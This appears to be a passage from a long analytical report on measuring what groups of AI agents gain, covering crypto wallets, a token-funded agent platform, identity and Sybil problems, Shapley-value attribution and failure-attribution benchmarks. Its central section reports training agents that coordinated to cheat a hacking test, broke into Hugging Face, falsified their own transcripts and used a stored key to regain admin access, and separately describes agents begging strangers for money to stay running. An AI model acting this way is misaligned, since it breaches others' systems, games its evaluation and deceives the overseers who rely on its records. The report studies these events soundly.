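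A public wallet doesn't show who made a trade. Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether software had acted alone or a person had signed the transaction, even for the four projects with public addresses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that an agent with a wallet isn't necessarily independent, because its operator can still shut down the servers it runs on. Growth in a wallet's balance may therefore reflect accumulation by the operator rather than the agent.

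An analyst could measure a group's holdings by clustering the wallets as Ling and colleagues did, reading every balance on the same two dates, and subtracting money owed to customers. None of the payment counts above includes wallet balances.

### Records that are not public

Hodge lists three other agent payment standards: Google's AP2, which verifies that a user authorized a purchase; ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, for buying things inside a chat; and MPP, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, for payments between machines. Of the four, only x402 has its full volume directly visible on public blockchains. The x402 sellers that Levine mentions, which are web-scraping, browser and image companies, all accept cards too, so they also have customers who don't use x402.

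| Kind of record | What it could show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Card and bank payments | Purchases, refunds and a named account holder | Banks, card networks, payment processors, sellers |
| Cloud and model bills | Compute that an agent used, and who paid | Cloud providers, AI companies, the operator |
| Platform accounts | Balances in credits or tokens, and transfers between agents | The platform |
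| Delivery logs | Whether a payment bought anything | The seller |

These records would show some of what a blockchain can't. A card company usually knows its customer's name, and a seller's logs could show whether any of lnpay's payments bought something. But each company sees only part of an agent's finances. An agent could earn money on one platform, spend it on a second company's servers and charge the rest to its operator's card. An analyst with only the platform's data might conclude that the agent was profitable when its operator was losing money.

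Blockchain payments may become harder to follow. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared bank for agents, because money in separately funded wallets tends to sit idle. Payments between agents would change their account balances at the bank without moving any tokens. In experiments, the shared bank reduced idle money by 52% to 77%. An analyst who tracked only token transfers would miss these payments, and would need to read the bank's accounts as well.

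### When agents have to pay to keep running

On some platforms, agents seek money because the designers made them need it to keep running. iLands, which the startup PawLogic launched in July 2026, lets users create AI characters, each with its own identity, memory and token balance. Thinking, sending messages and using tools cost tokens. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), an agent that runs out goes dormant but keeps its history and assets. Users can buy tokens for their agents, and agents can earn more by working for people or for each other.

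The agents soon began asking strangers for work. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) summarizes a report that *Nature* published on September 25. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received more than 50 messages from iLands agents in one week. Another agent offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and said it needed the money to survive. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith describes getting more than a dozen offers in three days to do his research, typically for about $25.

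According to Infobae's *Agentes de inteligencia artificial vinculados a iLands mandan correos e intentan cobrar* (2026), PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologized and said an internal investigation had found that nobody instructed the agents to send the emails. Even if that is true, an agent that has to pay for every step has a reason to look for paid work. PawLogic could test how much this charge matters by giving some agents free tokens and comparing how many requests for money each group sends.

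An operator can also create the same pressure. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email whose sender identified itself as a Claude agent. The sender said it had a wallet with $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. If this is accurate, the agent's assigned task was to make money, as in Vending-Bench.

Some iLands agents earned money. Newmoney, a Greek business site, reports that an agent called Pip told the philosopher Henry Shevlin by email that it could afford about two and a half more months of activity. Shevlin posted the email online. According to iLands, one reader then gave Pip a $20 job, and another paid $50 for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. These payments followed unusual publicity, so they are weak evidence of what a typical agent could earn.

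The business magazine Inc. Russia provides better evidence about the platform as a whole. It reports Tang's estimate that users still buy about 80% of the agents' tokens. If some of the other 20% comes from agents paying one another, not all of it is new money. The platform displayed a count of more than 81,000 active agents in late September, so even one extra dollar each from outside would total more than $81,000. Only PawLogic has the records to check for such gains.

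Balances alone would miss part of what these agents own. PawLogic says that during testing, some agents formed a group called Sanctuary, which pooled tokens to rescue members that were about to go dormant. When the platform limited daily transfers, the group started keeping IOUs. An agent that lent 100 tokens would have a smaller balance but also a claim on another agent, and an analyst would need to count both. Another agent put studying and drawing architecture ahead of staying active. It spent most of its earnings on this work, earned almost nothing from it and went dormant. These accounts come from the company's own launch announcement, so they show what can happen on iLands but not how often.

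### How open is the market?

The significance of an agent's balance depends on what the agent can buy with it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent markets by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are. A permeable market and the human economy can affect each other. They expect that, unless people intervene, agent markets will emerge unplanned and be highly permeable.

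The simulated dollars in Vending-Bench can't buy anything outside the simulation. iLands, a designed market, is more open because it allows human customers. USDC is more open still, because its owner can exchange it for ordinary dollars and spend them almost anywhere. Adding the three kinds of balance together would make little sense.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that special currencies for agents could help insulate the human economy from trouble in agent markets. They don't think the separation could be complete, since agents would still need to deal with people and ordinary businesses. A separate currency would make measurement easier because money could enter or leave the agent economy only at certain exchange points. An analyst could record the flows there without tracing every payment between agents.

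Those records would still miss some effects on people. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Gains could therefore go mainly to people with the best agents, even if the agents kept nothing. They also warn of something like the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading is thought to have caused. A crash like that could do great damage in minutes, even if the agents ended the day with the same balances they started with.

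## What did investigators measure when agents formed a group on their own?

When a group of agents gains passwords, software or access to other people's computers, payment records don't show it. Investigators had to count these gains after July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Many of the agents got tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some set up a shared message board and worked together for days on ways to get a passing score. In the process, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

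OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The tens of thousands of agents all had the same operator, so they were already one group if a group is defined by common control. The board created a second, smaller group that OpenAI hadn't intended.

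### Who counted as a member

Nobody kept a list of the group's members, so the count depends on the rule used to identify them. OpenAI searched two models' ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 for text that marked the board's messages. Each transcript contains one agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues also had about 285 transcripts from an earlier selection, many of which the search had also found, so they worked with about 1,300 in all.

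This rule counts an agent that only read the board the same as one that wrote on it constantly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that saw the hacking on the board and decided not to take part. The figure of 1,200 is therefore closer to the number of agents the board reached than to the number that worked for the group.

The members were also far from a random sample. In its separate technical report, OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If that percentage counts each task once, the agents discussed no more than about 15 of the other 700. The size of this group is therefore weak evidence of how often agents with solvable tasks would form a group.

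### Did the transcripts cover the whole group?

Wijk and colleagues had both the transcripts and a copy of the board's contents, so they could check one against the other. If the board contains a message that no transcript shows an agent writing, the set of transcripts is incomplete.

Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI analyst search every transcript for the action that produced each one. The analyst found the agent and the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found only the likely agent, usually because the transcript ended early or was missing a stretch of activity. It couldn't identify who wrote the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

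With one miss in 100, the true share of messages by missing agents could plausibly be as high as 5%, so "well over 95%" is a best estimate rather than a minimum. The sample also estimates the share of messages covered, which can differ from the share of agents covered. If the set had missed 100 agents that wrote one message each, they would account for only 100 of about 63,000 messages, and there would be an 85% chance that the sample included none of them. The test also can't detect agents that only read the board.

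Even so, the method exposed a serious gap in the earlier selection. OpenAI had chosen those 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. When Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their writers, they succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the selection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not discover that agents had falsified some of the records until they had the fuller set.

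### Counting messages and attackers

The board held about 1.2 million entries intended as communication, but most were pieces of files that agents had split up. Wijk and colleagues grouped these pieces into about 6,000 files, averaging roughly 180 entries each, and counted about 63,000 other messages. With an allowance for entries they couldn't classify, the total was above 70,000. Counting raw entries would have given a figure about 17 times as high. A different method, which picked out important messages from the transcripts, gave about 110,000, probably in part because it included messages that agents tried and failed to post.

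A language model read every transcript and counted an agent as an attacker if it attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help, such as searching for leaked passwords. One such search therefore counts as much as hours of hacking. The share of agents that joined also depends on which agents are included. The 700 attackers are about 58% of all agents on the board, but of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

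Wijk and colleagues don't give an error rate for these flags. In a separate search for agents that considered alerting a human, the model flagged ten cases, but only three to six were correct. False alarms distort counts of rare behavior most, so the count of 700 is probably more reliable, but still rough.

### What the group gained

OpenAI counted access rather than agents.

| Gain | Amount |
|---|---|
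| Hugging Face user credentials that an agent found and shared | 14 |
| Hugging Face production workers on which agents ran commands | 41 |
| Private Hugging Face code repositories that agents downloaded | 4 |
| Administrator accounts that OpenAI's responders removed on July 20 | 22 |

These rows can't be added together, because one administrator account may give access to more than all 14 user credentials combined. Agents also gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure and, by July 13, to the internal service that OpenAI used to supply them with software.

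Copies of a credential add no access, so the group still has 14 credentials even if all 1,200 agents read them. The group's holdings can also shrink, which a running total of everything it ever obtained would not show. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, and some agents noted that their credentials had stopped working.

Knowledge and tools were harder to lose. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. On July 19, agents running on a different model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access at OpenAI. Counting only what running agents held would have missed this material, because many of the agents that produced it had already stopped.

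Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They kept working for days, however, because they had read the test's published description and believed the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. According to OpenAI, the agents' scores did not improve, so the extra days of work did not advance their own goal.

### How influence was spread

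The agent that inherited the founder's notes became an important coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as other agents took over coordination of the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that these percentages are uncertain because they compare counts from two ways of identifying an assignment.

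Counting only direct assignments understates how far the coordinator's instructions spread, because agents often passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues traced where work came from for 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%, or roughly 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents.

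Copies of one model might have chosen the same work without being assigned it, so an assignment alone doesn't show that one agent changed what another did. The investigators therefore also had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. They squared the ratings, so one message rated 5 counts as much as 25 messages rated 1. By this measure, influence was highly concentrated in a few messages. The choice of measure affected the results for the afternoon of July 11, when about 60% of all messages and files concerned the attack, compared with about 90% of the highly important ones.

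These ratings are a better measure of influence than a message count, but we can't tell from them what the reader would have done without the message. A few exchanges are more informative because the reader had already written down its doubts. In one that OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't cause unauthorized harm, then went ahead after another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline. In another, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner, asked the group for consent, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected.

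In an accident around 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, probably because some outside process ended them. By early that day, all 11 agents that the AI analysts had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone, and activity on the board had dropped sharply. Because many ordinary members had stopped too, the drop doesn't measure the coordinators' influence. A proper test would stop only the coordinators in one run and the same number of randomly chosen members in another.

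### What the records left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued until July 19, but both were outside the scope. Wijk and colleagues therefore can't say whether this group was larger or more capable than others that formed during training. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and removed some details to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say these details weren't important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

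The data had gaps even within the period. Agents also communicated outside the main board, although OpenAI estimates that it carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same internal service. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of a message and the action it supposedly caused.

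At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions or results that agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. But the automated search missed some falsified records that the investigators already knew about, and a skillful forgery would be hard to spot, so 7% is best read as a minimum. OpenAI's technical report says that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators. The two reports came out on the same day, and Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's beforehand.

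The investigators also relied heavily on AI analysts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. Their analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and wrote well over a thousand pages. One analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no case of deliberate deception, but said they might not have noticed one.

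This makes the message counts and the 100-message trace more trustworthy than the descriptions of what agents wanted. Someone can check a count against the board or repeat a trace, as OpenAI did. But outsiders would need OpenAI's data to repeat the work independently, and Platformer points out that the company wasn't required to publish this much detail.

### Test-takers or a collective?

The counts fit two different descriptions of the group. Rao describes a dispute between people who see an early machine civilization and security skeptics who see an ordinary failure involving poor isolation, exposed passwords and excessive privileges. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar is closer to the skeptics because he considers the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. He would prefer accounts written like accident reports.

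The best evidence of why agents joined the attack comes from 100 that joined during the hour when the most agents did. An AI analyst tagged the reasons each agent had written down, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
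| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The agents' main aim was clearly to pass the test. Greenblatt (2026) likewise calls the attack an offshoot of their effort to cheat. The coordinator also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the test, whereas an agent that wanted access for its own sake would probably have stayed interested. However, the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterward, so it may have run out of budget.

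Even so, trying to pass a test doesn't rule out power-seeking. The task called for attacking one program through one specified flaw, and access to Hugging Face went far beyond that. Most of these agents resemble the one in the earlier example that had an invoice to pay and an empty account, because they broke rules to finish a job they couldn't otherwise do. The 66 with a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials are more worrying, since they may have wanted access before knowing what they would use it for. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to inspect these tags carefully, so the tags can't establish exactly how many agents belong in each group.

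Some agents also took risks for the group by running experiments that could end their own attempt but give others information about the scorer. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators, Cotra explains that the volunteers usually had little budget left, and that many agents thought they had already failed. An agent in that position had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment backed out of a riskier version when its turn came, because it expected the risk to outweigh the benefit. This is evidence that agents helped one another, but weak evidence that they generally put the group first.

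In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport objects to inferring motives from written reasoning at all. Studies have found that models sometimes give plausible reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer, and models may also borrow language from science fiction. This is a good objection to the table of motives, but it doesn't affect the count of credentials or the evidence that agents ran commands on 41 workers. A commenter on Newport's post replies that describing agents in terms of beliefs and goals can still lead to testable predictions. For example, agents might have stopped much sooner if they hadn't believed the scorer would check their methods.

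OpenAI could check this in a properly sealed environment by telling half of a new set of agents that any correct answer will pass. If those agents submitted the answer and stopped, trying to pass the test would explain most of the behavior. If they kept collecting credentials, the evidence of power-seeking would be much stronger. The experiment would have to use another model because OpenAI has locked away the one used in the attack.

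The group may also not have formed entirely "on its own." Nobody told the agents to form it, but they had learned habits in training that made it more likely. Newport first described the swarm as a way for one program to divide up its work, then corrected this on September 1 to say that many hundreds of separate agents had been running and that the model's training had favored cooperation. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the company trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and that some of this training took place while an earlier unintended board existed.

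That history also makes OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" less reassuring. OpenAI found in its own review that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose during one of the training runs behind the model, though the combination of causes may have been unusual. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble before the attack.

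The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Newport quotes, describes three successive AI "civilizations", each built on the remains of the one before. The records only partly support that continuity. OpenAI erased the first board when it rebuilt the service on July 6, so the July 8 group couldn't have inherited its messages, though the model may have kept habits from training. The July 19 agents did inherit the key and code in shared storage. Redwood Research argues that coordination like this could give AI agents a lasting foothold inside a company even if each agent cares mostly about its immediate task. The July 19 agents show how part of that could happen, since they regained access without repeating the earlier group's work.

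## To which agent or operator does a group's gain belong?

OpenAI ran every agent in the July incident, so the investigators knew the operator from the start. An analyst studying a public platform usually doesn't know who operates the accounts. If 400 accounts there gain $16,000 in a month, the analyst has to find out which of them belong together, how much each contributed to the gain, and who should be held responsible for it.

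A group's gain can be attributed to different agents or operators, depending on whether the test is who received it, who contributed most to it, or who knew how it was obtained. Suppose one agent finds a stolen discount code, a second uses it to buy goods cheaply, and a third sells them and collects the money. Payment records would show the whole profit going to the third agent. The first may have contributed more, because there would have been no profit without the code. The second agent's operator might be the only person who knew that the code was stolen.

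### Which accounts belong together?

The 400 accounts could belong to one operator that openly runs 400 agents, or to one that pretends to be 400 people. They could also belong to 400 unrelated customers of the same AI company. Or one agent could have created the other 399. The HHI depends heavily on which of these is assumed, as the earlier worked example showed.

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to undermine a system. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, cite the case of someone who generated music synthetically, streamed it from many fake accounts, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. Fake accounts can also hide a large holding. If a platform reviews only accounts with more than $1,000, an operator with $200,000 can avoid review by splitting the money evenly among 400 accounts. An operator that openly runs 400 agents might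 have the same balances, so an analyst can't recognize a Sybil attack from balances alone.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of combining unrelated accounts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share the same hash of their model's weights. This hash, a short digital fingerprint, identifies the model but not the operator. Similar behavior is also weak evidence that accounts are related, since copies of one model often make the same choice without any contact.

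| Evidence that two accounts belong together | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Both agents run the same model | Unrelated customers can use one model |
| Both connect from one internet address | Several people can share an address, and addresses change |
| One wallet funded both accounts | A wallet provider may fund thousands of customers |
| One agent's record names the other as its creator | A user can avoid creating such a record |
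| Both carry an ID from the same operator | Someone may have stolen or borrowed the ID |

Several kinds of evidence together are more convincing than any one of them, provided they don't share a cause. For example, two customers of one wallet provider may have the same funder, model and internet address because the provider supplies all three.

### IDs for agents and their operators

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues illustrate their proposal with scam calls. A user tells an agent to make the calls, and it creates many subagents, possibly through several AI companies. The telephone service records each subagent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, investigators trace any subagent's ID back to the original agent, and then to the user through the company that ran that agent. An analyst could use the same links to add up what the subagents hold.

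This works only if nobody can alter an ID on its way to the telephone service, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing methods such as digital signatures could deal with these threats. Making sure that the links exist is harder. A user can copy the text from one agent into a new one by hand, and the company running both agents may not notice the connection. Users can also run agents on their own hardware or choose a company that doesn't issue IDs. A company could catch more of these cases by comparing a user's inputs across agents, but Chan and colleagues consider that invasive and perhaps suitable only when the stakes are high.

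Missing links matter more in long chains. If a company records 95% of the links between agents and their creators, and misses the rest at random, an investigator can follow a chain of ten links all the way back only about 60% of the time.

An agent's ID doesn't necessarily identify its operator. Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore propose identity binding, which means confirming the identity of a person or company and then linking an agent to it. They compare it to a license plate, which doesn't tell other drivers who owns the car but lets the authorities look up the owner.

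South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how a user could prove that an agent is acting for them. Their system builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings from an airline's site. It uses three digital tokens:

- A user ID token, which a login provider signs, identifies the person.
- An agent ID token describes the agent and can include its known limitations.
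- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

A travel site could check these tokens before letting an agent buy a ticket. It could also count how many agents the same person had authorized, which would help measure accumulation. But a group can still spend a lot when each agent's limit is low. If a user authorizes 400 agents to spend $50 each, the group can spend $20,000 without any agent exceeding its permission.

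These systems would work best for operators who don't mind being identified. Someone planning a Sybil attack could pay 400 people to lend their identities, and every token would be valid. That would at least cost more than opening 400 anonymous accounts.

### What exists by late 2026

In the United States, much of this is still guidance. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an agent standards initiative, which Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes as an effort to inform voluntary guidelines. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on October 27, sets out NIST's principles for identifying agents.

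Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its actions should go into a log that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

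The government has the same problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to the official Doug Cossa.

People already use OAuth every day to give apps limited access to their accounts, and Google's AP2 payment standard verifies that a user authorized a purchase. The EIP-8004 registries list hundreds of thousands of agent identities, but a registration doesn't have to reveal the operator. An analyst can therefore find many agents with some kind of ID but can't count on tracing a random agent to a person or company.

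### The privacy objection

A system that lets analysts count one person's agents together also lets others track that person. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to that of cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. If several services record an agent's ID, they could combine their records to learn its user's habits, even if the ID contains no name. Advertisers could then target the agent, and governments could force companies to reveal who uses it. Chan and colleagues add in their 2025 paper that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

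South and colleagues discuss credentials that allow selective disclosure, so an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without naming that person. This protects privacy well, but it isn't enough for measuring concentration. If 400 agents each prove that a real person is responsible for it, an analyst still doesn't know whether it is the same person for all of them.

One compromise is to give each operator a different code on each platform. A platform could then add up an operator's accounts without learning the operator's name, and two platforms couldn't easily compare their lists. But an operator with 100 agents on each of four platforms would look like four smaller operators. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only under set conditions, much as internet providers sometimes give customer details to criminal investigators, though its records would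 be an attractive target for thieves.

Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services should require IDs mainly where agents can have a large effect, such as in large financial transactions. That is a sensible way to limit the burden on ordinary users, but it would miss a group whose agents each gain $40 a month. A rule based on an operator's combined total would catch such a group, but a platform needs some form of ID to calculate that total.

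### Dividing a joint gain

Once an analyst knows who the members are, they have to divide what the group gained. Suppose agent C has an account on a marketplace, and agents A and B each find goods to sell but can't sell them without C. A and C together gain $60, and so do B and C. All three together gain $90 rather than $120, because A and B compete for some of the same buyers. Every other combination gains nothing.

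The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each member a share of the $90 equal to the average amount that member adds across every possible order of joining the group.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| A, C, B | $0 | $30 | $60 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| B, C, A | $30 | $0 | $60 |
| C, A, B | $60 | $30 | $0 |
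| C, B, A | $30 | $60 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$20** | **$20** | **$50** |

In general, for a group of *n* members, member *i* gets

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is any set of members that doesn't include *i*, |S| is its size, and v(S) is what it would gain. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the group's members in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The second is the amount *i* adds by joining S.

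The shares always add up to the group's total gain. Two members that add the same amount to every set of other members get equal shares, and a member that never adds anything gets nothing.

Removing one agent at a time, as in the tests of influence, gives different credits. Without A, the group gains $60, so A gets credit for $30, and the same goes for B. Without C, the group gains nothing, so C gets credit for all $90. These credits add up to $150, although the group gained only $90. Removal is still the right way to find out what would happen if a platform suspended C's account, but an analyst shouldn't report the sum of these credits as the group's gain.

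### Why the shares depend on identity

Suppose C splits its marketplace account in two, one for listing goods and one for receiving payment, and a sale needs both. The business is otherwise unchanged, but if the analyst treats the accounts as separate members, each gets a Shapley value of $32.50. C's total share rises from $50 to $65, while A's and B's shares fall to $12.50 each.

Splitting doesn't always help. If C's second account is only a spare, so either one is enough to make a sale, each gets $17.50 and C's total falls to $35. The removal method would give each account $0, because the group loses nothing if either one is removed.

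| How the analyst counts the members | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are separate | $20 | $20 | $50 |
| C has two accounts, and sales need both | $12.50 | $12.50 | $65 |
| C has two accounts, and either is enough | $27.50 | $27.50 | $35 |
| A and B have the same operator | $45 together | | $45 |

The last row shows that merging members also changes the result. A and B together get $40 as separate members and $45 as one, because once merged, neither can replace the other as C's partner. If one operator runs all three agents, it has the whole $90. An analyst therefore needs to settle which accounts belong together before calculating anyone's share. Otherwise an operator could raise its apparent contribution by dividing an essential job among several accounts, or lower it by keeping spare accounts.

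The Shapley value also depends on what every possible combination of agents would have gained, which an analyst seldom knows. A group of 20 agents has more than a million combinations. Sampling a few thousand random orders in which the agents could join gives a good estimate with far less computation, but the analyst still has to know what groups that never existed would have gained, and payment records don't show this. In a simulation, experimenters can run some of those groups and measure their gains.

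Even then, they have to decide what the missing agents do. The $60 for A and C assumes that B does nothing. If B joined a competing group instead, A and C might make only $40. The same difficulty arose in the two-key door example, where an agent's empowerment depended on what the other agent did.

A Shapley share doesn't measure what an agent deserves. C gets the largest share because A and B can't sell without C's account, and it would get the same share if it had stolen that account.

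### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Researchers have done more work on the related problem of finding which agent caused a team to fail. They give a language model the log of a failed run and ask it to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, has 184 such logs, labeled by people. It defines the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

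Naming the agent is much easier than finding the step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the benchmark's original methods, which shows the model the whole log at once. With GLM-5.2, this method found the right agent in 62.5% of cases and the right step in 17.9%. The paper's own method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces errors along those connections. It found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%.

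Better records also help in assigning blame. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, concluded that developers can't reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with full records and software to rerun them.

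| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues' method | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro sample, Deng and colleagues' method | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The best figures come from the newest test, which is also easier in some ways. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run to a chosen point and inserts an error, so the cause of each failure is known. The labels on its 12,326 failed runs are therefore more trustworthy than those a person could provide by reading logs. But a team that fails without an inserted error may make several mistakes that interact. The 80.3% also includes runs with only one agent, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out of its own tests because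 models already get nearly all of them right. The 85.4% covers only 89 runs from multi-agent systems.

The tests also use different definitions of what causes a failure. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent misses it. Under Who&When's definition, the research agent is responsible, because correcting its error would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Both definitions are reasonable, so two accurate methods could name different agents for the same failure.

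Experts don't agree much either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed every step of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of failure, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. Some experts may simply have been stricter than others. But in the paper's example, two analysts blame different steps because one expects the team to search the web first, while the other thinks it is fine to start by writing code. People probably agree more about which agent to blame than about which step, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did.

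In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at this than earlier results suggested, because the earlier tests accepted only one answer. Their models matched the experts' rankings much better than random guesses did, but this agreement doesn't prove that either the models or the experts found the cause.

These methods would be harder to apply to a group's gains. A failed run usually has a correct answer to compare it with, and when Chen and colleagues withheld that answer, accuracy at naming the agent fell from 65.9% to 59.1%. There is no correct answer for how much money a group should have made. The methods also look for one responsible agent, whereas in the marketplace example C and at least one partner are both necessary. The runs are also small. The longer ones in the set from In and colleagues average 33 steps, while the group in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more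 than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could trace most messages to their writers, but that alone doesn't show how much each message contributed.

### Running it again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers can't tell a cause from something that merely happened at the same time by reading a log. They want researchers to restore a run to an earlier point, change one thing in what the agent sees, and let the run continue. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to do this for teams, in which the experimenter keeps everything before one agent's decision the same, gives that agent a different message or action, and compares the results.

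*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a chosen step many times, measures how the range of outcomes changes, and uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among steps that depend on each other. Its tests against known answers have so far used artificial examples. An analyst could apply the same idea to divide responsibility among agents.

An error in a rerun can go unnoticed if reruns are compared only with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position of the random number generator, so the copies all had the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Saving that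 position removed every difference.

The final grade was the same in every run, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and it doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's behavior. But it gives a good reason to compare a rerun with the original run before removing any agent. Otherwise, an analyst might credit agent B with a gain that came from chance differences between the runs.

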